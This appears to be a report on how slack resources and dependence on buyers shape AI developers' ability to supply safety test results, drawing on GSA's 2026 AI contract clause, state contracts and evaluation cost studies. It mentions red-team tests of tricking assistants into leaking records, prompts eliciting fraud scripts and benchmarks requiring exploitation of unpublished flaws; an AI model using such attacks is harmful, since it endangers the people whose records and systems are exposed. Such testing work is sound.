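# How organisational resources shape AI developers' ability to meet buyer-demanded safety testing

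## What are buyer-demanded safety tests, organisational slack and resource dependence?

Buyer-demanded safety testing is testing of an AI system, or evidence of testing, that a customer makes a condition of purchase or counts in a supplier's favour when comparing bids. Government departments and large companies both make such demands. Two ideas from organisation theory help explain why some developers can respond more easily than others. Organisational slack means the resources a firm has beyond what its current commitments require. Resource dependence is a firm's need for something that another party controls, which gives that party influence over the firm.

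Suppose a government benefits agency wants an AI assistant to help its staff look up rules and draft letters to claimants. Its tender requires every bidder to submit results from an independent test of whether outsiders can trick the assistant into disclosing claimants' records. Two companies read the tender. One has 40 employees and its own model, which it built for public administration. The other is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, and has several thousand employees. The contract would double the small company's annual sales but barely change the frontier developer's.

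### What the buyer asks for

The test in the tender is a safety evaluation, a structured test of whether an AI system has dangerous abilities, behaves harmfully or has safeguards that fail. To evaluate abilities, testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network. To evaluate behaviour, they might give it a long piece of office work and check whether it takes steps that nobody authorised. The benefits agency cares mostly about safeguards, so its testers would write hundreds of messages designed to get round the assistant's restrictions and count how many succeed.

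Buyers use "safety testing" to mean three different requests. The agency asked for one of these, a test result. A result covers only one version of a system, so a developer that updates its model every few months may have to repeat the test if the buyer wants evidence about the version its staff are using.

The agency could instead have asked for a document describing the developer's testing, including which risks the developer looks for, who decides whether a model is fit for release, and what happens when it fails. Such a document is usually cheaper to supply, and also easier to supply without doing much testing. A developer that produces the documents a buyer wants without changing its practice is engaging in symbolic compliance.

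Finally, the buyer can demand the right to test the product, before purchase or during the contract. The buyer then does much of the work, but the developer still has to provide access and staff who can answer questions, and it gives up control over what the buyer tests for.

The word "independent" in the tender also limits who may run the test. A developer knows its own model well and has the fullest access to it, but it has an interest in a good result. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practices. Somebody has to pay it, and it needs time to learn the system.

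A government body can also do the testing. In the United States, that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the standards institute NIST. According to Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, CAISI and its predecessor have had agreements since 2024 to evaluate models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. A developer without such an agreement, presumably including the 40-person company, has to find its own evaluator. Buyers have a practical reason to rely on outside testers, since agency purchasing teams, Tillipman argues, generally lack the expertise and test environments to assess an advanced model's cyber capabilities from scratch.

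### How a purchase condition differs from a law

A purchase condition applies only to companies that want the sale, whereas a law requiring safety tests would apply to every developer within its scope, including those that don't want to sell to the government. If the 40-person developer ignores the benefits agency's tender, it loses the chance of a contract, but it pays no fine and can still sell to everyone else.

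That freedom ends when the supplier signs the contract, because the condition then becomes a contractual duty. A supplier that breaks it can lose the contract. In the United States, it may also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which prohibits false claims for federal money, if it certified that it had met a condition when it had not.

A buyer's condition is harder to distinguish from a law when the buyer is a government. A 2026 US executive order set up a framework under which developers may give the government early access to frontier models, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. Tillipman argues that the government can still compel developers through procurement. Agencies can make participation a condition of tenders and contracts without a new statute, and the US government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to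 federal business. Her argument is about what agencies can do, since the order itself does not compel any developer to take part. A bank or hospital group that made the same demand could withhold only its own business.

Purchase conditions can also affect companies that never deal with the original buyer. Suppose the 40-person developer does not bid but licenses its model to a large IT contractor that does. The contractor answers to the agency for the whole system, so it will want test results from the developer. Some contracts require the main contractor to pass a duty on to its suppliers, which is known as flow-down. Even without such a term, Tillipman points out, contractors have a strong incentive to pass obligations on to suppliers, because a supplier's failure can make the contractor's own certifications false. "Wanting the sale" therefore includes wanting sales to the government's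 suppliers.

A condition of this kind usually takes one of two forms, which Tillipman calls a floor and a discriminator. A floor is a requirement that every bidder must meet, so a bidder without independent test results is ineligible, however good its product or low its price. A discriminator is an optional feature that improves a bidder's score. If the benefits agency makes test results a floor, the small developer has to obtain the test or drop out. If the agency instead gives them 10 points out of 100, the developer can skip the test and try to make up the points on price.

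Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often the more powerful form at first, because suppliers change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. She warns that it can later become a floor. This order matters for a company with little money, because it has time to prepare while the test only earns points.

### Organisational slack

Suppose the independent test costs $150,000 and takes two months of an engineer's time (both figures are invented). Whether the small developer can have the test done depends on how much money and staff time it has left after meeting its other commitments.

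Richard Cyert and James March gave an early definition of that remainder in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of people who stay only as long as the firm gives them enough reason to. Slack is the difference between the firm's resources and the "payments required to maintain the coalition" (quoted in Suzuki, 2013, *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*). In an AI company, the coalition would include engineers who could earn more elsewhere and a cloud provider that expects payment each month.

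L. J. Bourgeois put more weight on what slack is for. His 1981 definition, which Suzuki also quotes, describes a "cushion of actual or potential resources" that lets an organisation adapt to internal pressures, respond to outside pressures for a change in policy, and initiate changes in strategy. A buyer's demand for tests is an outside pressure of this kind.

Slack is different from size. Say the 40-person developer has $4 million in the bank and will need $3.8 million of it for wages and computing before its next income arrives. That leaves $200,000 in free cash, and the test would use three quarters of it. A frontier developer with $10 billion in the bank and $10 billion promised to data-centre suppliers would have no free cash, though it would very likely have slack in other forms.

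Researchers commonly divide slack into three kinds, which Bogetoft and Kerstens (2024), in *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack*, describe as follows:

- *Available slack* is resources that the firm has not yet committed to any use. The small developer's $200,000 of free cash is an example.
- *Recoverable slack* is excess resources that the firm's operations have absorbed, and that it could release by working more efficiently. A frontier developer might have a research group with more people than its project needs, and could move some of them to safety evaluations.
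- *Potential slack* is resources that the firm could obtain from outside by borrowing or by selling new shares. The small developer's investors might put in another $1 million if they thought the agency contract was within reach.

Recoverable slack includes only excess resources. If the small developer has one security engineer and the product would stall without her, her time is not slack, even though the company could assign her to the test.

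Kinds of slack also differ in how fast a firm can use them. Vanacker, Collewaert and Zahra (2017) note in *Slack Resources, Firm Performance and the Institutional Context* that cash is the easiest resource to redeploy. Staff and other resources already tied to current operations take more time and effort to free, and a new round of investment may take longer still. If a tender closes in six weeks, good prospects of raising money may not help a company that has no cash.

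Researchers outside a firm usually measure its slack with ratios calculated from company accounts, as Marlin (2014) does in *Industry Influences On Organizational Slack*. His measures of available slack include the current ratio, which is current assets divided by current liabilities. He measures potential slack as debt divided by equity, on the reasoning that a firm with little debt has room to borrow more. For recoverable slack, he divides administrative expenses, and separately research spending, by sales.

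Marlin chose these ratios for listed manufacturers, and some would be misleading for AI developers. Research is the main business of a company that trains models, so a high ratio of research spending to sales need not mean it has resources to spare. A debt ratio is also of little use for assessing a start-up that raises its money by selling shares.

Scholars disagree about whether slack is good. According to Bogetoft and Kerstens, management scholars value it as a buffer and a source of funds for new projects, while economists tend to see it as waste because a firm that could produce the same output with fewer resources should do so. In a review, Suzuki links the dispute to managerial discretion, since managers have wide freedom to spend uncommitted resources well or badly. The small developer could spend its $200,000 on the test, a sales campaign or bonuses.

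Slack can also help a firm refuse a buyer's demand for safety tests. Suzuki notes that a firm with slack can get through competitive difficulties without changing itself drastically, and one such difficulty is losing a contract to a rival that has its test results ready. A firm with a lot of slack can afford either to run the test or to lose the contract, and its choice will depend partly on how much it needs the buyer.

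### Resource dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of that need in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). In his definition, one party depends more on another the more it cares about goals the other can help or hinder, and less the more easily it can reach those goals elsewhere. Any expense or difficulty in going elsewhere adds to its dependence. The small developer depends heavily on the benefits agency if the contract would double its sales and no other agency is buying. If six other agencies have similar tenders open without the test requirement, it depends on the benefits agency much less, although it wants the revenue just as badly.

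Emerson then equated the power of A over B with the dependence of B on A, which he wrote as Pab = Dba. Here A is the agency and B is the developer. The same holds in the other direction, Pba = Dab, so each party can have power over the other. Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, so it makes no sense to call the agency powerful without saying over whom. The agency may have much power over the 40-person company and almost none over the frontier developer.

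He defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. This power is visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do. So when a developer hands over safety test results at a buyer's request, the handover alone does not show whether the developer gave way to the buyer or had planned to run the tests anyway.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, built a theory on the idea that organisations rely on resources held by other organisations, which gives the holders influence over what they do. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, summarise the central claim that outside organisations have power over a firm, and may constrain its behaviour, if they control resources vital to its continued operation. In the invented case, that resource is revenue. Dependence makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee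 it, and Pfeffer and Salancik attach further conditions to successful outside control.

Mutual dependence is the extent to which a buyer and a supplier each need the other. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors and Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. General Motors could not easily get bodies in volume from anyone else, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors. Emerson measured one side's advantage as its power over the other minus the other's power over it (Pab minus Pba). He added that equal power does not cancel out, since two parties that badly need each other can each still exert considerable control. If the benefits agency can choose among ten adequate assistants, it has little need of any one supplier. If only the frontier developer's model can do the work, the agency may relax the test requirement to keep that company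 in the competition.

### Ability to pay and reason to comply

Slack affects whether a developer can pay for the tests a buyer demands, and dependence affects whether it has reason to comply. The 40-person developer has a strong reason to comply but little money. The frontier developer could easily find the money, but this one contract gives it little reason to spend it, unless other customers want the same results or it has already run the test for its own purposes.

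The answers can affect each other. A small company that needs the buyer may be able to pay for the test because the likely contract persuades investors to fund it. A large cash reserve makes a company less dependent on any single buyer.

If neither company bids, their absence looks the same to the agency, but the remedies differ. The small developer might bid if the test were subsidised or if several agencies agreed to accept the same result, while the frontier developer would need a contract large enough to be worth the effort.

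## What do government and enterprise buyers require of AI developers?

The benefits agency in the invented tender required every bidder to submit an independent safety test. The US government's most detailed contract clause for buying AI, GSAR 552.239-7001, is less demanding. It comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to buy commercial products. The clause requires suppliers of large language models to protect government data, report incidents and changes, and accept testing by the government. GSA's first draft did not require developers to commission a safety evaluation, and no such requirement appears in the published summaries of the version now in force.

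GSA released a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June, then issued the clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. It used a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own purchasing regulation without formal rulemaking. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts, and GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. The terms may therefore change again.

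### The March draft

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the contractor one continuing duty to test its product. The contractor had to make commercial efforts to improve its detection of bias, unreliable answers and illegal or prohibited content, including by regularly checking the system's output against verified factual sources. The draft set no pass mark, did not require an outside tester and did not mention tests of dangerous abilities.

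The documentation duty was broader. On request, the contractor had to supply existing commercial documents that showed its compliance, such as a system card (a developer's own description of a model, its limits and its test results). The word "existing" suggests that a firm could hand over what it already had, which would have helped a small firm, but the list also covered any other information the government needed to monitor the system's performance and risks. The only testing methods GSA named were those for detecting breaches of the Unbiased AI Principles, a federal policy that AI bought by agencies should be truthful and politically neutral.

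GSA kept most of the testing for the government. Agencies could run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor they chose, at any time and using their own benchmarks. The contractor had to provide the tools and interfaces for these tests. The government could share the results but did not have to reveal the test data or methods, so a developer could not be sure beforehand that its product would pass.

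The draft also required several kinds of notice. The contractor had to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and give daily updates until it was resolved. It had to give 30 days' notice before a planned material change to the AI systems it had disclosed to the government, and before adding an AI supplier or materially changing an existing one. A separate rule covered changes that weakened the system's safety guardrails, made its answers less truthful or increased bias. The contractor had seven days from identifying such a change to describe it and explain how it had evaluated it. A developer that made no such change would have had nothing to report under this rule, however little testing it did.

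The March draft would also have removed some safeguards. Developers configure models to refuse certain requests, and safety evaluations often check whether those refusals hold. The draft would have barred a system sold to the government from refusing to produce an output on the basis of the contractor's or its supplier's discretionary policies, although GSA added that nobody would have to retrain a model. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the rule as a general version of the demand that led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The commentary adds that some refusals exist because the developer knows the model is unreliable on a subject, so switching them off could break the draft's own requirement for truthful answers.

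Memorandum M-25-22 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets general policy on how federal agencies acquire AI. GSA took its definition of an American AI system from the memorandum. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) links the memorandum to the clause's rules on moving data to another supplier. Neither the definition nor those rules concern safety testing.

### What GSA changed in June and September

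GSA kept the government's right to run its own tests in both later versions. The June draft included slightly more detail on disclosure. It would have required the government to disclose its data or methods only when it relied on them to terminate a contract after the contractor had failed to correct a breach of the Unbiased AI Principles. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), or ACT, a trade association for small and medium-sized technology companies, quotes these terms in its August comments.

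The September clause, as FedScoop quotes it, still lets the government assess safety, along with "other factors determined by the Government". That wording is broad enough to let an agency test for dangerous abilities. GSA also has some access to the expertise such tests need. Tillipman reports that in March 2026 CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a GSA platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI. Neither the clause nor the agreement obliges the government to run a particular test.

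In June, GSA tied the suspension of a model to performance problems that the supplier had not yet fixed. The September clause gives the government more power to act on a poor result by letting it suspend use at any time.

Some documentation and notice duties became easier to meet. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft protected trade secrets from the documentation duty. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that in September GSA kept the 72-hour limit for reporting security incidents but allowed some reports made under other federal security schemes to count towards it. Suppliers also have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause after learning of it. The seven-day notice requirement for weakened safety guardrails remains.

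According to MeriTalk, when a system works through several steps, such as searching for documents before it answers, the supplier must also make a summary of the recorded steps available to the government. This helps an agency check what the system did in a particular case, but it does not test what the system could do.

GSA relaxed its position on refusals in the June draft. Crowell & Moring report that it dropped the licence to use a system for any lawful government purpose, and ACT quotes replacement wording that limits use to the purpose and scope of the contract. FedScoop, MeriTalk and Legal 500 do not mention a ban on refusals in their summaries of the September clause, which could mean that GSA removed the ban or that the summaries left it out.

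Three other changes affect how much risk a supplier takes on when it signs:

| Term | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI capabilities, including AI that a contractor uses to do the work | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except in common commercial products or where its role is incidental | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
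| Accuracy and neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | The same principles, with a ban on intentionally adding partisan judgements through the choice of training data | Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for breach | Supplier pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Cap on costs, with written notice and a chance to correct the breach before termination | Supplier pays no more than 25% of the value of the affected order |

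The cap matters most to a firm with little spare cash. On a $400,000 order, for example, a supplier could owe up to $100,000 for removal and also lose the remaining income. Without a cap, the small developer in the invented tender could not have known whether its $200,000 of free cash would cover the removal costs.

### How flow-down reaches a small firm

Many companies that sell AI products to the government build them on another company's model. The Mondaq commentary gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. It uses a model from an AI provider under standard online terms, which it accepted with a click and cannot negotiate. The March draft would have affected this company as follows:

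1. GSA adds the clause to its standard supplier contract. The company has 60 days to accept it or lose its place on the list from which agencies buy.
2. The model provider becomes a "Service Provider" under the clause, because it provides or licenses an AI system that the contractor uses for the government. It has signed nothing with the government.
3. The company becomes responsible for the provider's adherence to the clause. The provider has to restrict its staff's access to government data, for example, and keep that data separate from other customers' data.
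4. The company asks the provider to accept these duties. The provider can refuse and point to its standard terms.
5. The company now has to choose between finding another provider, giving up the sale, or promising the government something that it cannot guarantee.

GSA's draft stated that the clause would override conflicting commercial terms, including the provider's. The clause would therefore take precedence in the sale between the government and the small company. It would not ordinarily bind a provider that had never agreed to it, so the government's practical remedy would be against the small company.

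The company may also be unaware of changes it has to report to the government. For example, the provider might update its model, and the new version might be easier to trick into disclosing private records. The provider may not announce this, and the company may not have the staff to detect it.

In June, GSA tried to divide the duties by role, defining developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers and assigning a set of obligations to each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these obligations would still reach companies outside the main contract.

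The September clause uses a narrower test. The main contractor must pass duties on to a subcontractor only if the subcontractor handles government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI system. The provider in Mondaq's example would probably still meet that test, because the tool sends it government documents to process. The result might be different if the company ran an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters have been published) on its own servers, because the model's developer would then never receive the documents.

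GSA also changed the contractor's duty to check its suppliers, and now requires the contractor to use best efforts to conduct due diligence on them. According to Legal 500, the contractor can rely on a supplier's written statements and on existing audit or certification documents. A model provider could therefore prepare one set of documents for hundreds of small customers, which would take far less work than answering each of them separately. The disadvantage is that the contractor can satisfy this duty without seeing any test results.

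Some of the notice periods also take into account that the contractor sits between the government and the model provider. If a provider withdraws a model, the contractor has five business days from the provider's notice to tell the government. Other deadlines are harder to meet because the contractor may depend on the provider to learn about a change in time. For example, it must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as replacing the model. Legal 500 advises contractors to write these duties into their supplier agreements, but that is of little use to a company whose supplier offers the same online terms to everyone.

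### Small firms' objections

In its comments on the June draft, ACT told GSA that a typical member of the association has fewer than ten developers, no compliance staff and no in-house lawyer. Paying an outside lawyer to review the flow-down terms once could use up a meaningful share of such a firm's profit on a government contract.

ACT first objected to secret tests, because a firm could spend heavily on meeting the Unbiased AI Principles and still lose its contract if an agency interpreted them differently. ACT accepted that the government could not publish the exact test questions, since developers would build models to pass them. It asked instead for a general description of the benchmarks at signing that the government could not change later, and for a fixed period to correct a failure. Small firms could then check their own products before bidding.

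ACT also objected to the duty to report changes. The June draft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" the system's trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. Modern software can change hundreds of times a day, partly through automated tools, and almost any change could affect security. ACT argued that small firms could not collect all these reports and that contracting officers would learn little from them.

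ACT also objected to GSA's June definition of a developer, which included a party that tests a language model, even if that model never processed government data. ACT feared that independent security researchers could therefore become subject to the clause and decline to test models before release. If ACT read the definition correctly, a clause meant to make GSA's purchases safer would have made safety testing harder to obtain.

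ACT argued that the terms together would favour a handful of large, well-funded companies that could absorb uncertain costs and staff continuous monitoring. This was a forecast by an association whose members stood to gain from lighter terms, and ACT did not estimate how many of them would leave the federal market.

Large companies raised some of the same problems, which makes small companies' comments harder to dismiss as self-interested. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the Unbiased AI Principles. BSA, a software trade association, argued that companies that only provide access to models would probably be unable to comply. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, urged GSA to fix flow-down obligations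 for open-weight developers, which it called unworkable (PSC, 2026). Money alone does not solve problems like these, because, as ACT pointed out, a contractor cannot audit the training decisions behind someone else's open-weight model, and a large contractor would have much the same difficulty.

GSA accepted several of the objections in September, though not all of them:

- *Open-source developers.* ACT wanted GSA to exclude those who do not host services. Because flow-down now depends on handling government data, many of them should fall outside it. Main contractors also need not apply the rules on foreign control to fully open models, whose developers publish their code and data as well as their weights. Open-weight models do not get this exception.
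- *Popular products.* ACT had warned that the June exception for common commercial products might exempt ChatGPT but cover a small firm's specialist medical model. The September clause covers commercial products whenever a language model is a material feature, and it expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools.
- *The Unbiased AI Principles.* GSA mostly removed the term, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements.
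- *Disclosure of tests.* FedScoop's account of the changes does not include the advance description of benchmarks that ACT wanted. Nor does it mention help for small businesses or a study of the clause's effect on them, both of which ACT had requested.

Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

### State governments and corporate buyers

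AI contracts signed by US states contain few safety terms. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of the provisions, 77% were standard terms found in most contracts. Transparency provisions, such as audit and reporting rights, made up 5.3%, and cybersecurity provisions 3.0%. Only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability, a category that includes bias testing.

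These figures are shares of provisions, not contracts. One well-written testing clause could matter more than 50 standard ones, so a low percentage does not prove that a contract lacks a testing duty. But the paper describes a case in which the gap had serious consequences. Michigan bought an automated system to detect fraud in unemployment claims, and 93% of its accusations were wrong. Neither the original contract nor the one for the system's replacement included meaningful terms on bias testing or independent performance audits.

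Some public buyers ask for more. In San José, a privacy office first assesses the risk of each AI purchase. If the risk is high, the supplier has to complete a fact sheet on training and test data, performance and updates. City staff review the fact sheet, then test and monitor the system. Suppliers of low-risk products don't have to complete one. Kim and Kesari want states to adopt a similar system and make the fact sheet a condition of winning and renewing contracts. They also argue that clear standard terms help small companies, which often have no staff who specialise in dealing with government.

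One state's terms can also reach many other buyers. In a separate set of more than 600 state AI contracts, over four in five came from a purchasing scheme in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. Omitting or adding a test requirement in those terms therefore affects every buyer that adopts them. A shared requirement could be much cheaper for a small developer than a different test for each state, provided every buyer accepted the same result.

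Companies that buy AI usually set their conditions in private contracts, so outsiders see less of what they require. But government contractors are also corporate buyers of models, and the September clause shows one standard of evidence they can use. According to Legal 500, the clause lets them rely on a supplier's certificates, audit reports and written statements.

A certificate may show only that a company manages its work in an orderly way. To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, an auditor checks whether it has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and set up a process for correcting problems. The certificate does not cover a model's performance, so a certified developer could still sell a model whose safeguards fail under a determined attack.

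Other standards come closer to testing the product. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), includes technical tests of the agent as well as checks of the company's procedures. Even a good result in such a test gives the buyer limited information. For instance, a bank may learn that its customer-service agent does not disclose account details, but not whether the underlying model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

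This limit is reasonable from the bank's point of view. The bank would bear most of the losses if its own agent leaked customer records, but a cyberattack planned with the same model would probably harm someone else. A corporate buyer therefore has good reason to pay for tests of its own application, but much less to pay for tests of dangerous abilities.

### Testing for dangerous abilities before release

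Governments have a stronger interest in those abilities. The voluntary framework under the US executive order of June 2026 deals with them directly, focusing on cybersecurity. Under the framework, as Tillipman describes it, a developer can ask the government whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's abilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it qualifies. The developer may also give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and it helps choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

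A covered designation is a judgement that the model is capable enough to need special handling. A purchasing officer who took it as a finding of safety or a mark of quality would be misreading it.

Officials completed the detailed framework by the beginning of August, but CBS News reported in September that the White House had not published it or indicated when it would. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even disclose that a company took part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process productive. But when a test's standard and result are both secret, other buyers can rely on it only by trusting what the developer or the government tells them.

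Participation could become a condition of purchase in three ways, according to Tillipman. Each depends on a different part of government:

- *Congress could pass a law on what agencies may buy.* It did this with Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that they met the standard, and other public and corporate buyers then started to ask for the same documents.
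- *The president and the purchasing agencies could act through formal policy.* An executive order leads to guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, and agencies turn that guidance into contract clauses. The Department of Energy followed this path with the Unbiased AI Principles. Its clause binds subcontractors at every level.
- *Individual agencies and contractors could act on their own.* An agency might award points for participation in a tender, or consider it when deciding whether a supplier is responsible enough to receive a contract. A main contractor could demand the same commitment from its model provider.

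The second route is in use for other AI conditions. GSA, for example, imposed the September clause through a class deviation, without a new law. But FedScoop, MeriTalk and Legal 500, in accounts dating up to November 2026, do not mention any duty in the clause to take part in pre-release testing. On the first route, Tillipman noted in June that the framework had no statute behind it and might never get one. Use of the third route is the hardest to establish because the evidence would be scattered across thousands of tenders and private supplier agreements.

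If an agency did make participation a minimum requirement, the effect on small developers would depend on how it wrote the condition. The framework is meant for models with advanced cyber abilities, so the 40-person company with a model for public administration probably has nothing that would qualify. A rule that applied only to covered models would not affect the company. But if the rule required every bidder to have gone through the process, the company could lose the contract because its model lacked the cyber abilities to qualify for testing.

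The government's tests of dangerous abilities currently depend on voluntary agreements with a few large developers. GSA's published purchase conditions apply to many more companies, but they mostly cover data handling, notice of problems and the accuracy of answers.

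## What does the testing cost, and which costs stay the same for a small firm?

The cost of meeting a buyer's condition depends mostly on the evidence the buyer wants. Sending an existing document costs almost nothing, while published figures for new tests and audits range from under $2.50 in computing fees to several million dollars a year. A small developer also needs to know how much of the total is a fixed compliance cost, which does not fall when the developer sells less.

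| Cost | Does it grow with sales? | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | No | Harder tasks, costlier models, repeated runs |
| Specialist staff | Mostly no | New kinds of test, more answers to score by hand |
| Outside evaluator | Mostly no | Deeper checks, more of the company to examine |
| Secure access | Mostly no | More evaluators, more sensitive material |
| Documentation | Mostly no | More products, buyers that want different forms |
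| Repeat testing | No | More frequent updates |
| Delay to sales | Yes | Longer tests, more valuable sales held up |

A large developer usually spends more on testing in total because it has more products and releases. But its testing costs are unlikely to grow as fast as its sales, because testing a model takes much the same work whether it has ten customers or ten million.

### Computing

Tests that need only one short answer per question are cheap to run. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, tested six commercial models for use by Nigerian financial technology companies. They gave each model 160 prompts designed to make it write fraud scripts, and asked it to label 150 messages as safe, suspicious or scam. They ran both tests under three sets of instructions. The API fees, which model providers charge for requests sent by software,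 came to less than $2.50 for all six models.

Even this cheap test found serious faults. Without safety instructions, GPT-4o mini flagged 81.8% of legitimate bank messages as suspicious or fraudulent. The researchers conclude that any Nigerian fintech team could afford such an evaluation, but their cost figure excludes labour. A specialist in Nigerian fintech security reviewed every message label, and one person scored 2,880 responses by hand. At one minute per response, the scoring alone would have taken 48 hours and, at an assumed $50 an hour, cost $2,400, almost a thousand times the API fees.

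Computing costs are much higher for tests of agents, which may take dozens of steps to finish one task. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, using nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each run cost about $1.84, some 4,000 times the cost of one response in the Nigerian test. The benchmarks measured ability in coding, web navigation, science and customer service but did not cover cybersecurity, so the total is only a rough guide to the cost of a safety evaluation of agents.

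A developer with one product would not need to test nine models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used the leaderboard's records to calculate that running one agent through a selection of its benchmarks costs a median of about $800. The cost varies widely with the choice of model. On one software benchmark, a single task cost between $0.08 and $32, and the most expensive run of GAIA, a test for general assistants, cost $2,829.

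One run may not be enough, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service test in which performance could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight runs of the single agent in Ndzomga's calculation would cost about $6,400, which the 40-person developer in the invented tender could pay. The buyer would have good reason to ask for eight runs, since an assistant that protects claimants' records only most of the time is not safe enough.

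Evaluators can save money by using fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The shorter tests still ranked agents in nearly the same order, but they were much less reliable at predicting an agent's score on the full test. A buyer could therefore use a shortened test to compare bidders, but would need the full test or a new pass mark to check whether a bidder meets a minimum standard. Ndzomga studied tests of ability, and the method could be risky for tests of safeguards. It would drop an attack that almost never works, although a buyer might want to know about the one model it works on.

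For some dangerous abilities, the test material is expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said in July 2026 that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer suggested letting its model search for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the purchase price, but the test would involve other people's real systems.

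### How computing costs are changing

The cost of running a test is falling for models of a given ability and rising for the most capable ones. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model used on three benchmarks by their market price between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and did more reasoning per question.

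At those rates, a year later a $10,000 test would cost $1,000 to $2,000 for a model with fixed abilities, and $30,000 to $180,000 for a developer whose model had to stay at the frontier. So a small company with a specialised product may see this part of its bill shrink while a frontier developer's grows. The estimates are rough, partly because they rely on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. They also use market prices, whereas a developer that runs its own model pays for the hardware but not a seller's margin.

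Harder tasks add to the cost. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, found that when a task takes a human twice as long, running a model on it costs about twice as much. METR, a third-party evaluator, found that the length of task models can complete doubles about every seven months. From these two trends, Bova projects that the cost of a full evaluation would rise about 3.3-fold a year if evaluators keep pace by choosing longer tasks. METR has since reported faster progress, which would make the cost rise faster.

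Bova then simulated what happens when evaluators cannot afford the full test. In his model, the full test covers tasks that the system has anywhere from a 90% to a 10% chance of completing. Evaluators with too little money drop the hardest tasks first. He checked whether they would still notice when a system became able to do tasks that take a person about two weeks.

How much a tight budget affected the results depended on how evaluators calculated them. Many evaluators set a danger level as a share of tasks solved, which Bova represented with a score that gives harder tasks more weight. Without the hardest tasks, a system could not score enough points to reach the danger level, so evaluators noticed the danger late or not at all. METR's method fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. It worked well even on tight budgets because evaluators could use the curve to estimate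 performance on tasks they had not run.

This may be somewhat encouraging for a small developer, since recording each task's difficulty costs little. But Bova generated his simulated results from the same type of curve that METR's method fits, which gives that method an advantage it might not have with real systems. His model also covers only abilities that improve steadily with task length, so it does not show how far a developer can cut a test of whether an assistant leaks private records.

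### Staff, evaluators and access

Setting up a test takes labour before any computing begins. Kapoor and colleagues report that preparing a single agent benchmark could take a person-week. At an assumed $4,000 a week, preparing nine would cost $36,000, nearly as much as all the leaderboard's runs cost. This expense is the same however many customers a developer has. The team's shared software cut the set-up time to hours, so a small company that can reuse such software avoids much of the cost.

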